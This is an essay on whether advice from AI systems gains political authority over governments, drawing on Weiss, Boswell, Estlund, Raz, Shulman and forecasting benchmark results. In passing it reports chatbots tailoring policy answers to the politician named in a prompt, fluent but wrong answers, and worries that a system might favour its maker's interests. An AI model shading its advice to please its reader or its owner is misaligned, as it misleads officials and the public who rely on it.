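# The political authority of advice from advanced AI systems

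## What it means for advice to have political authority

Advice has political authority when a government acts differently because of who gave the advice. Scientific committees, budget offices and policy modellers have all held such authority to some degree, and since the 1970s scholars have studied how governments use their advice. More recently, governments have begun to consult AI systems, mostly chatbots, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. An AI adviser is an AI system whose output serves as a recommendation or assessment in a public decision that people formally make.

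The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying an AI tool on a real bill, the "active pension", a tax break for people who keep working past retirement age. He found the results astonishing, even down to specific wording, but gave no details of the tool. The episode appears in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a 2026 report by Oliver Marsh for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland.

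Suppose such a tool recommended a lower ceiling on tax-free earnings, on the grounds that most of the money would go to people who would have kept working anyway. Its answer also includes an estimate that the bill would bring some retired people back to work. The ministry might lower the ceiling, or it might file the answer and send the bill to parliament as drafted. An opposition party might also get hold of the answer and read out the part about wasted money but not the part about people returning to work. The text and its accuracy are the same in each case, so something outside the text must determine how the answer is used.

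### Authority over beliefs and authority over actions

A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, while a court order is a reason to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls a source of reasons for belief a theoretical authority and a source of reasons for action a practical authority. Epistemic authority is the theoretical kind, which a source has when its word is a good reason to believe something.

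*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a more exact definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. A source is an epistemic authority for a particular person, domain, time and goal (such as gaining knowledge) if it meets two conditions. The person must correctly believe that the source can and will help them reach the goal, and the source must be able to do so because it is in a much better position to know. For the pension bill, this means that the tool must know much more than the ministry's staff about how older workers respond to tax, and the staff must recognise that it does. A tool could therefore be an authority for a junior official but not for the ministry's chief economist. Authority in one domain also doesn't establish authority in another, since skill at forecasting employment is no evidence of skill at judging whether older workers deserve a tax break that younger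 ones don't get.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have this standing. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements. Others require only reliability and a superior position. Lange takes the second view, arguing that some AI systems already function so plainly as epistemic authorities that this counts against any theory requiring beliefs. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise, and with that rejects the idea that people could be obliged to rely on an accurate system. The dispute probably matters less for government than it seems to. A minister who wants to know how many pensioners will return to work needs a source that is usually right, and doesn't need to settle whether it has beliefs. It is harder to get evidence that the source is usually right about new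 laws.

In philosophy, political authority means the right to make binding decisions, which includes issuing directives, enforcing them and, on fuller accounts, placing people under a duty to obey. Advisers have no such right, and whether superior knowledge could give them one is a separate question. A budget office, for example, can publish an estimate but cannot bind taxpayers as a parliament can. The phrase has the weaker meaning given at the start when it is applied to advice, namely the power to change what a government does.

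Advice with political authority partly shares one feature of legitimate authority. Most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's directives supply *content-independent* reasons, which come from the source of the directive, whatever the directive requires. For example, the ministry might receive the same paragraph about the pension bill under the name of an unknown consultant or under the name of the central bank. If it lowers the ceiling only when the central bank's name is at the top, its decision depends on who gave the advice.

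How much influence an adviser has is an empirical question, separate from the normative question of how much it ought to have. Political philosophers make the same distinction about states. They call a state a *de facto* authority when people generally obey it because they think it has the right to rule, whether or not it actually has that right.

The American tariffs of April 2025 may show that advice can influence policy without having political authority. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the published rates, and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, along with warnings that it was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch concedes that the link is unprovable. If officials did take the formula from a chatbot, the answer had far more influence than its content justified. Even so, this would be a doubtful case of political authority,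 because the administration did not present the tariffs as a machine's proposal, and officials can adopt a handy formula without deferring to its source.

Legitimacy has a similar double meaning. The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it believe in its right to rule. Most philosophers use the word to mean that this belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) also describes David Beetham's middle position, that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people involved. For public decisions, a workable definition of legitimacy is the quality of a decision or procedure that gives people, including those who lose, good reason to accept it.

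A legitimate decision can still be a mistake. If the German parliament debates the pension bill openly and votes for the higher ceiling, pensioners and taxpayers have good reason to accept the result, even if the tool's forecast was right and the money is wasted. A minister who lowered the ceiling because of the tool's forecast and told nobody might have chosen the better policy, but the people who lost by it would have had no reasoning to dispute and nobody to dispute it with.

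### What governments do with advice

Uptake is any effect of advice on a public decision, from full adoption to a change in how officials see the problem. The usual terms for it go back to Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how policy makers used social research. *Instrumental* use changes the decision itself, as when the ministry lowers the ceiling. *Conceptual* use changes how decision-makers understand a problem without settling any particular decision. *Symbolic* use means citing advice to defend a position already taken, or to show that officials consulted experts.

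This threefold scheme is a later simplification. Weiss's 1979 article describes seven models of research use, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) attributes four types of use to Weiss: instrumental, conceptual, tactical and imposed, where "imposed" covers rules that oblige officials to apply research. It credits the label "symbolic" to other scholars, though symbolic use overlaps heavily with Weiss's tactical use.

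Weiss thought direct, instrumental use of research was rare, and called the expectation of it "wildly optimistic". It requires a well-defined decision, people with the responsibility to make it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and someone who has worked out what information is missing. The research must then fit the choice, reach a clear result, arrive in time, make sense to its readers and not conflict with strong political interests. These conditions seem to be met rarely. The National Research Council estimates that evidence-based programmes accounted for less than 0.2 percent of US non-military discretionary spending in the 2011 fiscal year. An AI adviser makes some of the conditions easy to meet, because it can answer within the hour, in plain language and in the terms of the bill under consideration. It doesn't change whether the issue depends on information or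 who stands to lose from the answer.

Conceptual use is slower and probably much more common. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career bringing research and policy together, singles out Weiss's observation that officials use research mainly to "orient themselves to problems". An official who shelved the pension advice in spring may ask in autumn how much of the money from the next tax break would go to people who would have done the same thing without it. Anyone who counted only changed decisions would record the advice as ignored. Many of the ideas that spread this way are oversimplified or wrong, and Weiss called the result "endarkenment".

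*The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) divides symbolic use into *legitimising* an organisation and *substantiating* a position. A ministry legitimises itself when it makes a show of consulting experts so that others accept its claim to a budget or to control of a policy area, and what the experts conclude hardly matters. A ministry or party substantiates a position when it uses a particular finding to support its side of a dispute, as the opposition does with half of the pension answer.

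Boswell expects organisations that others judge by results to use knowledge instrumentally, and those that others judge by what they say and decide to use it more for legitimation. Boswell expects substantiating use to be common where people disagree about a policy but agree that evidence should settle the matter. The opposition can therefore gain from quoting a respected adviser if the quarrel over the pension bill is about how many people will return to work, but will gain little if it is about fairness between generations.

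Since nobody can read officials' minds, Boswell also lists outward signs of each use:

| Use | How the research is organised | Decision-makers' interest | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Tied closely to performance targets | Intensive, with findings taken up | No obvious interest in it |
| Legitimising | Only loosely tied to policy goals | Weak links to the research unit | Wide |
| Substantiating | Follows the lines of the dispute | Some, mainly in helpful findings | Selective |

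Boswell tested the scheme on the European Commission's immigration directorate, a case that the article itself describes as stacked in favour of symbolic use. It therefore shows that such use happens, but is little evidence of how often. In *The return of the expert*, Boswell (2020) finds all the uses together in Britain's handling of COVID-19. Ministers needed good advice because daily charts compared death rates across countries and would expose a failure. They stood beside scientists at press conferences to look competent, and people on different sides used scientific claims to support their positions. Boswell noticed a further motive for involving scientists, that ministers could blame the science if the policy failed.

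### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Weiss and Boswell describe what happens to advice once it arrives. A group around David Cash and William Clark at Harvard asked what advice must be like to have any effect. They concluded in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that information is more likely to influence action when its audiences see it as salient, credible and legitimate at the same time, and this has become a standard answer.

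*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a companion paper, defines the terms. Salience is relevance to a choice that somebody actually faces. Farmers, for example, need to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility is whether the audience thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks the process that produced the information was fair and took account of different people's values and concerns. This is legitimacy in Weber's sense, a matter of what people believe, and it applies to how the advice was produced rather than to the government's decision.

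Advice can do well on two counts and still fail on the third. The early Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments, worked to establish its credibility through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and its subject mattered to governments. But participants from developing countries began to question it because few scientists from poorer countries took part and their perspectives were missing. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, by contrast, focused on questions that were of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it.

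Raising one of these qualities can lower another. As Cash and colleagues point out, involving decision-makers in the work makes it more relevant to them, but it can also make the science look politically tainted. AlgorithmWatch found something similar in a small set of tests on chatbots. Guidance for officials often recommends adding context to a prompt, such as the name of the minister who will read the briefing. One test used a prompt for the policy position that the "evidence most strongly supports". Changing the named politician from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat reversed the answer, despite repeated instructions to base it on evidence. Fitting an answer this closely to its reader makes it more salient but, for the same reason, less credible. Similar changes had no such effect in some cases, so the tests show that the problem can occur, but not how often.

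In *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) criticize the scheme's three concepts as hazy and carrying a variety of meanings. Their criticism is fair, and it makes the scheme poor for measuring advice, but it works better as a list of ways advice can fail. For example, the pension tool could produce a relevant and accurate forecast, and people could still object that nobody outside the ministry chose the question and that nobody asked retired people who are too ill to work.

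### How AI enters policy work

AI advice probably enters government most often by the least formal route, when staff put questions to a chatbot, often without telling anyone. *GovChat* provides the first sizeable record of such exchanges, with 3,216 conversations from 15 American state and local jurisdictions between 2023 and 2026, obtained through public records requests. Policy analysis accounted for 20.2 percent of the conversations and contracting for 15.8 percent. *GovChat* also found officials handing value-laden judgements to the chatbot, and errors in 19 percent of the legal citations it generated. Ministers use chatbots too. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has spoken of using them for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

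Governments also build or commission their own tools. Switzerland has GovGPT, and Britain had Redbox, which could summarise documents and rewrite information as a Cabinet note. In summer 2025 Redbox had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products had become freely available to many departments. These tools mostly run on language models from outside companies, so a ministry may own the tool but not the model that generates its answers.

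A few governments have given AI a formal role. Albania has Diella, an "AI minister" for public procurement, and the United Arab Emirates has announced an AI adviser to its Cabinet. Boswell's signs suggest some caution in interpreting these appointments. A government that wants to look modern has reason to publicise its AI adviser whether or not it uses the advice, while an official who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a briefing without saying so may be giving AI more influence over policy.

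AI systems' abilities have changed quickly. Lange's paper cites a 2024 assessment that AI still struggled with complex reasoning, competition-level mathematics and strategic planning. As of late 2026, the strongest systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a forecast of how pensioners will respond to a tax break until the law has been in force for some years, and by then other things will have changed as well.

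## Whether knowing better gives an adviser the right to be obeyed

Suppose an AI adviser could forecast the effects of a new law as reliably as a computer checks a proof. A minister who rejected its advice would usually be making a mistake, and people would begin to ask why the minister should decide at all. Plato thought that the wise should rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls such rule *epistocracy*, and much of the recent debate about it starts from his argument against it.

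### The argument from expertise

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, builds the case for epistocracy from three premises:

1. The truth premise: some political decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on the procedure that produced them.
2. The knowledge premise: a few people know those standards better than everyone else does.
3. The authority premise: knowing better gives those few people the right to rule the others.

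If an AI system knows better still, the same premises imply that it should be in charge. The comparison with medicine makes this argument attractive, since nobody would put the treatment of a heart attack to a vote, and political decisions can also lead to deaths.

Some opponents deny the truth premise. They hold that only procedures can be fair or unfair, and that there is no further question of whether a law is good. Estlund thinks this view can't make sense of civil rights campaigns, since campaigners want a more just law as well as a fair vote. The view also leaves democracy with a weak defence. Tossing a coin between two bills is perfectly fair, because everyone has the same zero chance of affecting the result, and it costs much less than an election. People would object to the coin toss because they expect a vote to draw on at least some intelligence.

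The knowledge premise is also hard to deny. It requires only that some people judge political questions better than others, and almost everyone thinks that some people judge them much worse. Aristotle objected that even the wisest person would decide better with others, just as the best student in a class would score higher on a test with help from the next best. But Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy* (2003), points out that this is a reason to consult people, not to give them a vote, since the wise could listen to everyone and then decide alone. Aristotle also allowed an exception for someone so far ahead of the rest that consulting others would add nothing. It is hard to think of a human ruler who fits that description, but an AI system might, at least in forecasting.

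Estlund therefore grants the first two premises and disputes the authority premise, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from superior knowledge to a right to command the *expert/boss fallacy*. The comparison with medicine doesn't support that step, because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

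### Estlund's acceptability test

Estlund argues that authority requires more than knowledge. He thinks one person can have authority over another only if there is a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. Suppose Catholicism is true and the pope "has a pipeline to God's will", so he knows what God wants from the tax system. Atheists who doubted this would be mistaken but not mad or wicked, and Estlund concludes that the state may not coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine. A point of view can therefore be false and still qualified. But people who think their own race should rule the others hold a disqualified view, so their objections don't count.

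On this view, even if an AI adviser were right, anyone who reasonably doubted its judgement would have a valid complaint against being ruled by it. Whether such doubt is reasonable probably depends on the subject. If a system had beaten every rival forecaster for ten years, denying its forecasting skill might start to seem unreasonable, like denying that surgeons know anatomy, but a person could still reasonably doubt its views on fairness.

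Estlund's test also seems to threaten democracy, since many reasonable people doubt that majorities are wise. Estlund replies that a majority rules the minority on one decision at a time, whereas unequal voting power puts some people formally and permanently under others. That extra subjection needs its own justification, and without one, nobody has the authority to rule others in this way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a prisoner he privately thinks is innocent, because the trial was a public procedure with a decent tendency to reach the right verdict. Similarly, a properly passed tax law can bind someone even if it taxes them too much. A more accurate procedure might exist, but Estlund thinks democracy is the most accurate one that all qualified people could accept.

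Critics have raised several objections to this. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports doubts about whether qualified views can be separated from unqualified ones in a principled way. This does seem to be the weakest part of the theory, since Estlund never gives a full list. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test fails to block every form of rule by experts. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, claims only that incompetent people are not entitled to power over others, not that experts are entitled to it. Even if Brennan is right, this does little to support an AI system's authority, because it is an argument for taking votes away from badly informed people and leaves open who should have the power instead.

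### Whether an AI system escapes the worry about hidden bias

Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy. One is that people will reasonably disagree about who the experts are. The other, which Estlund calls the demographic objection, is that the experts may share biases that cancel out the benefit of their knowledge.

Estlund developed the demographic objection against John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes. Education may well make people wiser, but educated people may also be richer or whiter than average, and see less of how others live. A defender of Mill could correct for this by giving the extra votes to a group of graduates who match the population in race, class and gender. A doubter could still suspect that the group contained more racists than average, which nobody could realistically test, or that educated people tend to have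 some other distorting trait that nobody has thought of. Estlund thinks that neither suspicion is unreasonable, given the history of privileged groups in power, and that a reasonable suspicion is enough to block the extra votes.

An AI system seems better placed than a group of graduates to give impartial advice. It has no social class and no personal stake in pensions. Testers can also give it the same case ten thousand times, changing only the claimant's name. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger, 2026) reports that supporters of an AI candidate for mayor of Tama, a city near Tokyo, used a version of this argument. They thought machines would be free of politicians' stubbornness and personal flaws.

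However, an adviser without personal interests isn't necessarily neutral. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) reports a test of four language models on three versions of a well-known moral dilemma, in which saving several people means that one other person dies. When saving five people meant pulling a lever to redirect a runaway trolley, all four models agreed, and they chose to intervene more often than human participants did. When it meant pushing a person off a bridge, or letting one patient die, Anthropic's Claude was very hesitant and the other three models were quite willing. Engel attributes such differences to what companies do after the initial training on text, including their use of feedback from human raters, which they tend to keep private. Trolley dilemmas are very different from tax policy, so we can't infer much from this result about how far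 apart the models would be on a real bill. But it does show that systems with similar knowledge can have different values, and that users may not know which values they are getting.

Choosing the best performer may not help either. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that selecting voters for observed competence will often itself introduce bias. Something similar could happen when a ministry picks the AI system with the highest test scores, since whatever produced the scores may also have produced a slant that the test didn't measure. Testing an AI system can address more of the doubter's suspicions than any survey of graduates could, but testers can't check for a trait that hasn't occurred to anyone. The stakes are also higher, because one graduate's prejudice affects a single vote, while a slant in a system used by every ministry would skew all their advice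 in the same direction.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory seems to give a superior AI a much stronger claim to authority. On his *service conception*, authority exists to serve the people under it. Its main condition, the *normal justification thesis*, is that someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by treating their directives as binding than by deciding for yourself. Getting the matter right must also be more important than making up your own mind, which excludes choices such as whom to marry. *The Problem of Authority* (2006) revises parts of the account and defends it against critics who consider it insufficient.

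Viehoff's example shows the appeal of the idea that knowing better can give an adviser the right to be obeyed. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor on board cannot perform the resuscitation but can tell you how to do it. You already have a duty to help, and the best way to help is to do exactly what the doctor tells you. No vote or contract gives the doctor this authority. If an AI system knew more about tax than anyone in the finance ministry, officials who already have a duty to write good tax law would seem to be in the same position.

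Several philosophers think the theory leaves out something essential about authority. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) argues that doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for them to have authority over you. For example, you might do better by following a financial planner's every instruction. Ignoring one would then be foolish, but the planner would have no right to complain. In *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority*, Scott Hershovitz finds the normal justification thesis inadequate as a test for political authorities in particular. One reason someone might think so is that a government that took power in a coup could issue the same sensible tax code as an elected one, and people would comply equally well with the reasons that apply to them by obeying either.

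Other objections accept Raz's starting point but deny that experts can meet his conditions. One condition is that the person who obeys must be able to know who has authority, which Placani (2021) doubts is feasible. Viehoff explains that this is demanding because obeying an expert can make up for your own unreliability only if you are better at recognising the expert than at judging the original question. Suppose that on your own you would do the right thing in 70 cases out of 100, and the expert is right in 95. If you go wrong whenever you follow a false expert, you must pick out the real one at least 74 times in 100 to gain anything (since 0.95 × 0.74 is just over 0.70). False experts are sometimes right by luck, which would lower the figure.

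Political authority also has to cover nearly everyone in a country, so most citizens must have good reason to obey the same expert. Viehoff thinks this could happen with factual skill. People who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and people with different ideas about medicine can see that one doctor's patients recover more often. But people can judge another person's moral record only by their own considered moral views, so citizens with different values will reliably pick different moral experts. The same would presumably happen with AI systems, and Engel's results suggest that citizens would have different moral outlooks to choose from.

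Viehoff allows for a more limited kind of authority. If a democracy has already imposed a duty to reduce the spread of a disease, and following the government's chief scientist is the best way to do that, people may be obliged to follow the scientist's directives. An AI system could in principle have the same standing. Its authority would depend on a goal the public had set, and would end if the public changed the goal.

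### Two citizens and a perfect forecast

Suppose a country must choose between two trade agreements, and an AI adviser forecasts the effects of both exactly right. Out of every 100 people, the broad agreement would make 90 richer by €2,000 a year each through cheaper goods, and would cost the other 10, who work in an exposed industry, €4,500 a year each. The narrow agreement would make everyone richer by €900 a year.

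Ines and Paul both believe the forecast. Ines judges a policy by average income. Paul thinks that taking money from people is worse than failing to give it to them, so he gives each euro lost as much weight as three euros gained.

| | Broad agreement | Narrow agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Change for 90 people | +€2,000 each | +€900 each |
| Change for 10 people | −€4,500 each | +€900 each |
| Ines's score (average change) | +€1,350 | +€900 |
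| Paul's score (losses count three times) | +€450 | +€900 |

Ines prefers the broad agreement and Paul prefers the narrow one. If *w* is the weight on a lost euro, the broad agreement scores 1,800 − 450*w*, which is more than the narrow agreement's 900 whenever *w* is below 2. They disagree only about whether *w* should be above or below 2, and more data about trade would not settle that.

The truth premise still holds in this example. A third agreement that left everyone €200 poorer would be worse than either of the others on both citizens' scores, so some decisions are better than others. There might also be a correct value of *w*. But the knowledge premise fails for the adviser. The adviser knows all the effects of each agreement, but to know which agreement is better it would also need to know the right value of *w*, and its perfect forecasts are no evidence that it does.

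Suppose the adviser did know the right value of *w*, and it was 1.5. The knowledge premise would then hold and Paul would be wrong. The argument would still need the authority premise, and Estlund's objection to that premise would still apply, because Paul's view is reasonable.

The adviser can still help Ines and Paul a lot. It might point out that if each of the 90 winners gave up €500 a year, the money would exactly cover the losses of the other 10, and the winners would still keep €1,500 each. Both citizens would score this version at €1,350, so both would now prefer it to the narrow agreement. Many political disputes may have solutions like this, and a system that found them quickly would be very valuable. But it wouldn't end disagreement about values. A citizen who cared most about equality could object that 10 people would get nothing while their neighbours got €1,500, and some of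 the 10 might value their old jobs more than the compensation.

### Choosing goals and choosing means

Ines and Paul disagree about a goal, while the adviser is skilled at knowing what different means would achieve. König and Wenzelburger think the limit on algorithms in democratic politics should lie between goals and means. Algorithms can help choose means when the objectives are clear and stable and similar decisions come up often enough to learn from. Choosing among well-tried ways of detecting tax fraud meets these conditions fairly well, but abortion law doesn't meet them at all. Economic policy is in between, because nearly everyone wants more employment but people disagree about what to give up for it.

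König and Wenzelburger's deeper argument is that democratic politics exists partly to find out what its goals should be. A machine-learning system of the usual kind learns to do better by a measure that someone has fixed in advance, such as how often it correctly predicts that a borrower will default. Democratic politics has no such measure, and elections and free debate let a society revise its goals. Views about the roles of men and women, for instance, changed greatly over the last century. A system that had optimised family policy by the standards of 1920 would have become steadily better at pursuing goals that people were abandoning.

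The argument fits a credit-scoring program better than a current chatbot, which can discuss what a family policy is for and suggest goals that nobody had considered. This weakens the claim that the two kinds of learning are incompatible. A chatbot could well contribute to a public debate about goals, but it couldn't by itself change the public's mind, because a goal becomes the public's own only when people come to hold it.

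The division between goals and means is also hard to maintain, because people often discover what they value by seeing what a policy would do. Paul may not have known that he cared about losses to a minority until he saw the figure of €4,500. König and Wenzelburger accept that value questions return even after politicians have set an objective, because somebody has to decide what the system should optimise and what counts as good performance. An instruction to "raise incomes" would favour Ines if the programmers took it to mean average incomes. Officials who intend to hand over only the choice of means can therefore hand over part of the choice of goals without noticing, and procedures for keeping goals with the public have to deal with this.

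The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to the very wish to avoid public argument. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues against reforms meant to get better results by bypassing citizens' judgement, whether they give power to experts or to small groups chosen by lot. All such reforms require *blind deference*, which means obeying decisions over which citizens have no control. Patients who rely on a drug regulator aren't deferring blindly, since courts and parliament can hold the regulator to account. Lafont also thinks that these shortcuts fail to produce the intended results, because a society can't move far ahead of what its members believe. A government that signed the broad trade agreement on an adviser's word, without persuading people like Paul, could easily lose the next election to a party that promised to leave it.

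People may care less about control for its own sake than these arguments suggest. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money and paid 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to influence which organisations received the money, and they paid more when their influence was greater. But most expected, correctly, that others would also choose organisations they found acceptable, and the experimenters concluded that participants mainly wanted influence so they could steer the money. The participants were mostly students deciding about donations, but if voters are similar, many might accept rule by an AI system as long as they liked the results, whether or not it had a right to rule.

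In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher worries that this could happen without anyone deciding on it. He uses Estlund's argument as a model for a warning about *algocracy*, a situation in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and to understand them. Many critics worry that governments hide their use of algorithms, but Danaher is at least as worried about opacity, since people could know all about how a system is used and still be unable to follow its reasoning. He suggests that societies could resist such systems, but would then give up their benefits. They could also accommodate them, for example by improving people's ability to understand them, but he doubts this would be enough.

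Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks this conclusion is premature. Volkov argues that opacity makes human government illegitimate because it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers may not apply to them. This is a serious reply where an algorithm actually governs, but it doesn't excuse a minister who takes an AI system's advice, because the minister has the duties of any human decision-maker. If the 10 people who lose €4,500 ask why the minister signed the broad agreement, the minister owes them a reason for accepting their loss, and an accurate forecast of its size doesn't provide that reason.

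## The argument that trustworthy AI advice would be hard to ignore

A government may have no duty to obey an adviser but still be worse off if it ignores the advice. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that this would be true of advanced AI advisers. He expects AI to give reliable answers to factual questions that people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what another state intends or what effects a change in the law would have. He thinks leaders would follow these answers largely because doing so would help them stay in power.

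### Shulman's five premises

Shulman develops the argument over a long conversation, but it rests on five premises:

1. The accuracy premise: AI systems can answer contested factual questions better than people can.
2. The proof premise: people can establish that the systems are better and that their answers are honest.
3. The leadership premise: leaders want results, and will have AI systems that they trust.
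4. The blame premise: officials who follow the advice can cite it to protect themselves if things go wrong.
5. The voter premise: voters will punish leaders who reject advice that everyone knows to be the best estimate.

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he thinks did more than $10 trillion of damage. Local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to avoid trouble. With a trusted AI adviser, they could have reported the outbreak and pointed to its advice to protect themselves. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control prevented others from testing for the virus while its own test was delayed, and an adviser could have told the president how this would affect his chances of re-election. Officials also hesitated to pay for vaccines before the trials were over, partly because they feared buying one that didn't work. Shulman imagines a public system, "HonestGPT",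 whose estimates everyone knows. A minister who bought a vaccine on its advice would have an excuse if the vaccine failed, while one who refused would look much worse if the vaccine worked but came too late.

Shulman chose these examples knowing how the pandemic turned out. They show what a very good adviser could have changed, but they aren't evidence that a real one would have got the answers right in January 2020. However, he points out that people who understood the technology best were already more likely to think vaccines could come quickly.

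### How accurate AI forecasts have become

Wiblin objects that some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments, however clever the adviser is. Shulman replies that some people already forecast the answers to such questions better than others, so skill must make some difference. He conceded in 2024 that language models were not yet very good at this, but they have improved greatly since.

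The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten leading AI forecasters competes against ten human professionals. Both teams give probabilities for events in the coming months, such as whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question in six tournaments. A negative score means the professionals did better, and zero would mean the teams did equally well.

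| Tournament | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the gaps in 2026 is statistically significant. A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely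 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The ForecastBench result is the less convincing of the two. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Many of the questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous critic Dominus calculates that 442 of the forecasters did worse on these questions than the price and that none clearly beat it. A system could therefore have outscored most of the forecasters by repeating the price. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

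The best AI systems are therefore about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, which is short of what Shulman predicted. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this a great test case in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and expects a decisive answer within two years.

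A ministry may not need to wait for the answer, because it rarely employs the world's best forecasters. Alexander got a forecast from one AI system in five minutes for $8, whereas a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Robert de Neufville adds in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a single probability is of little use to a decision-maker, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change that. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the point is good, and it favours a system that can keep answering follow-up questions.

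### How a novice can judge an expert

Accurate advice will have little effect unless people can tell that it is accurate. Viehoff's example of the false experts showed why this matters, and Wiblin doubts that even an extremely good record would persuade people who already have poor judgement about whom to trust. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how novices, who have no confidence in their own opinions on a subject, could have good reason to believe one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

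Novices usually can't check experts' arguments, but they may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practised debater. This is probably even weaker evidence with chatbots, which tend to answer quickly and smoothly whether or not they are right.

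Evidence of bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies did. Shulman accepts that people would have similar doubts about ChatGPT if it recommended rules that suited its maker.

In his solution, computer scientists on the left and the right would each train their own system to predict events accurately, then look inside it to find what it represents as true. If all the systems gave the same answer, people who couldn't follow the technical work would still have a strong reason to believe it, much as they can believe in dinosaurs because scientists of every religion do.

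Goldman's analysis shows when a second system's agreement should make you more confident. Suppose a system answers "yes" for 80 percent of the policies that would succeed and 20 percent of those that would fail. If you thought a policy had an even chance of succeeding, a "yes" should raise your estimate to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. A "yes" from a second system that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently should multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if the second system is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, your estimate should stay at 80 percent.

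Systems built by rival parties would probably fall somewhere between these cases. They would have different owners but would have learned from much the same books, news and economic statistics, so an error common to those sources could appear in all of them. Their agreement would be good evidence that neither party had rigged its system, but weaker evidence that the answer was right.

### Why policy leaves a poor track record

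Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Only an astronomer can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about cars can see that a car starts after a mechanic repairs it.

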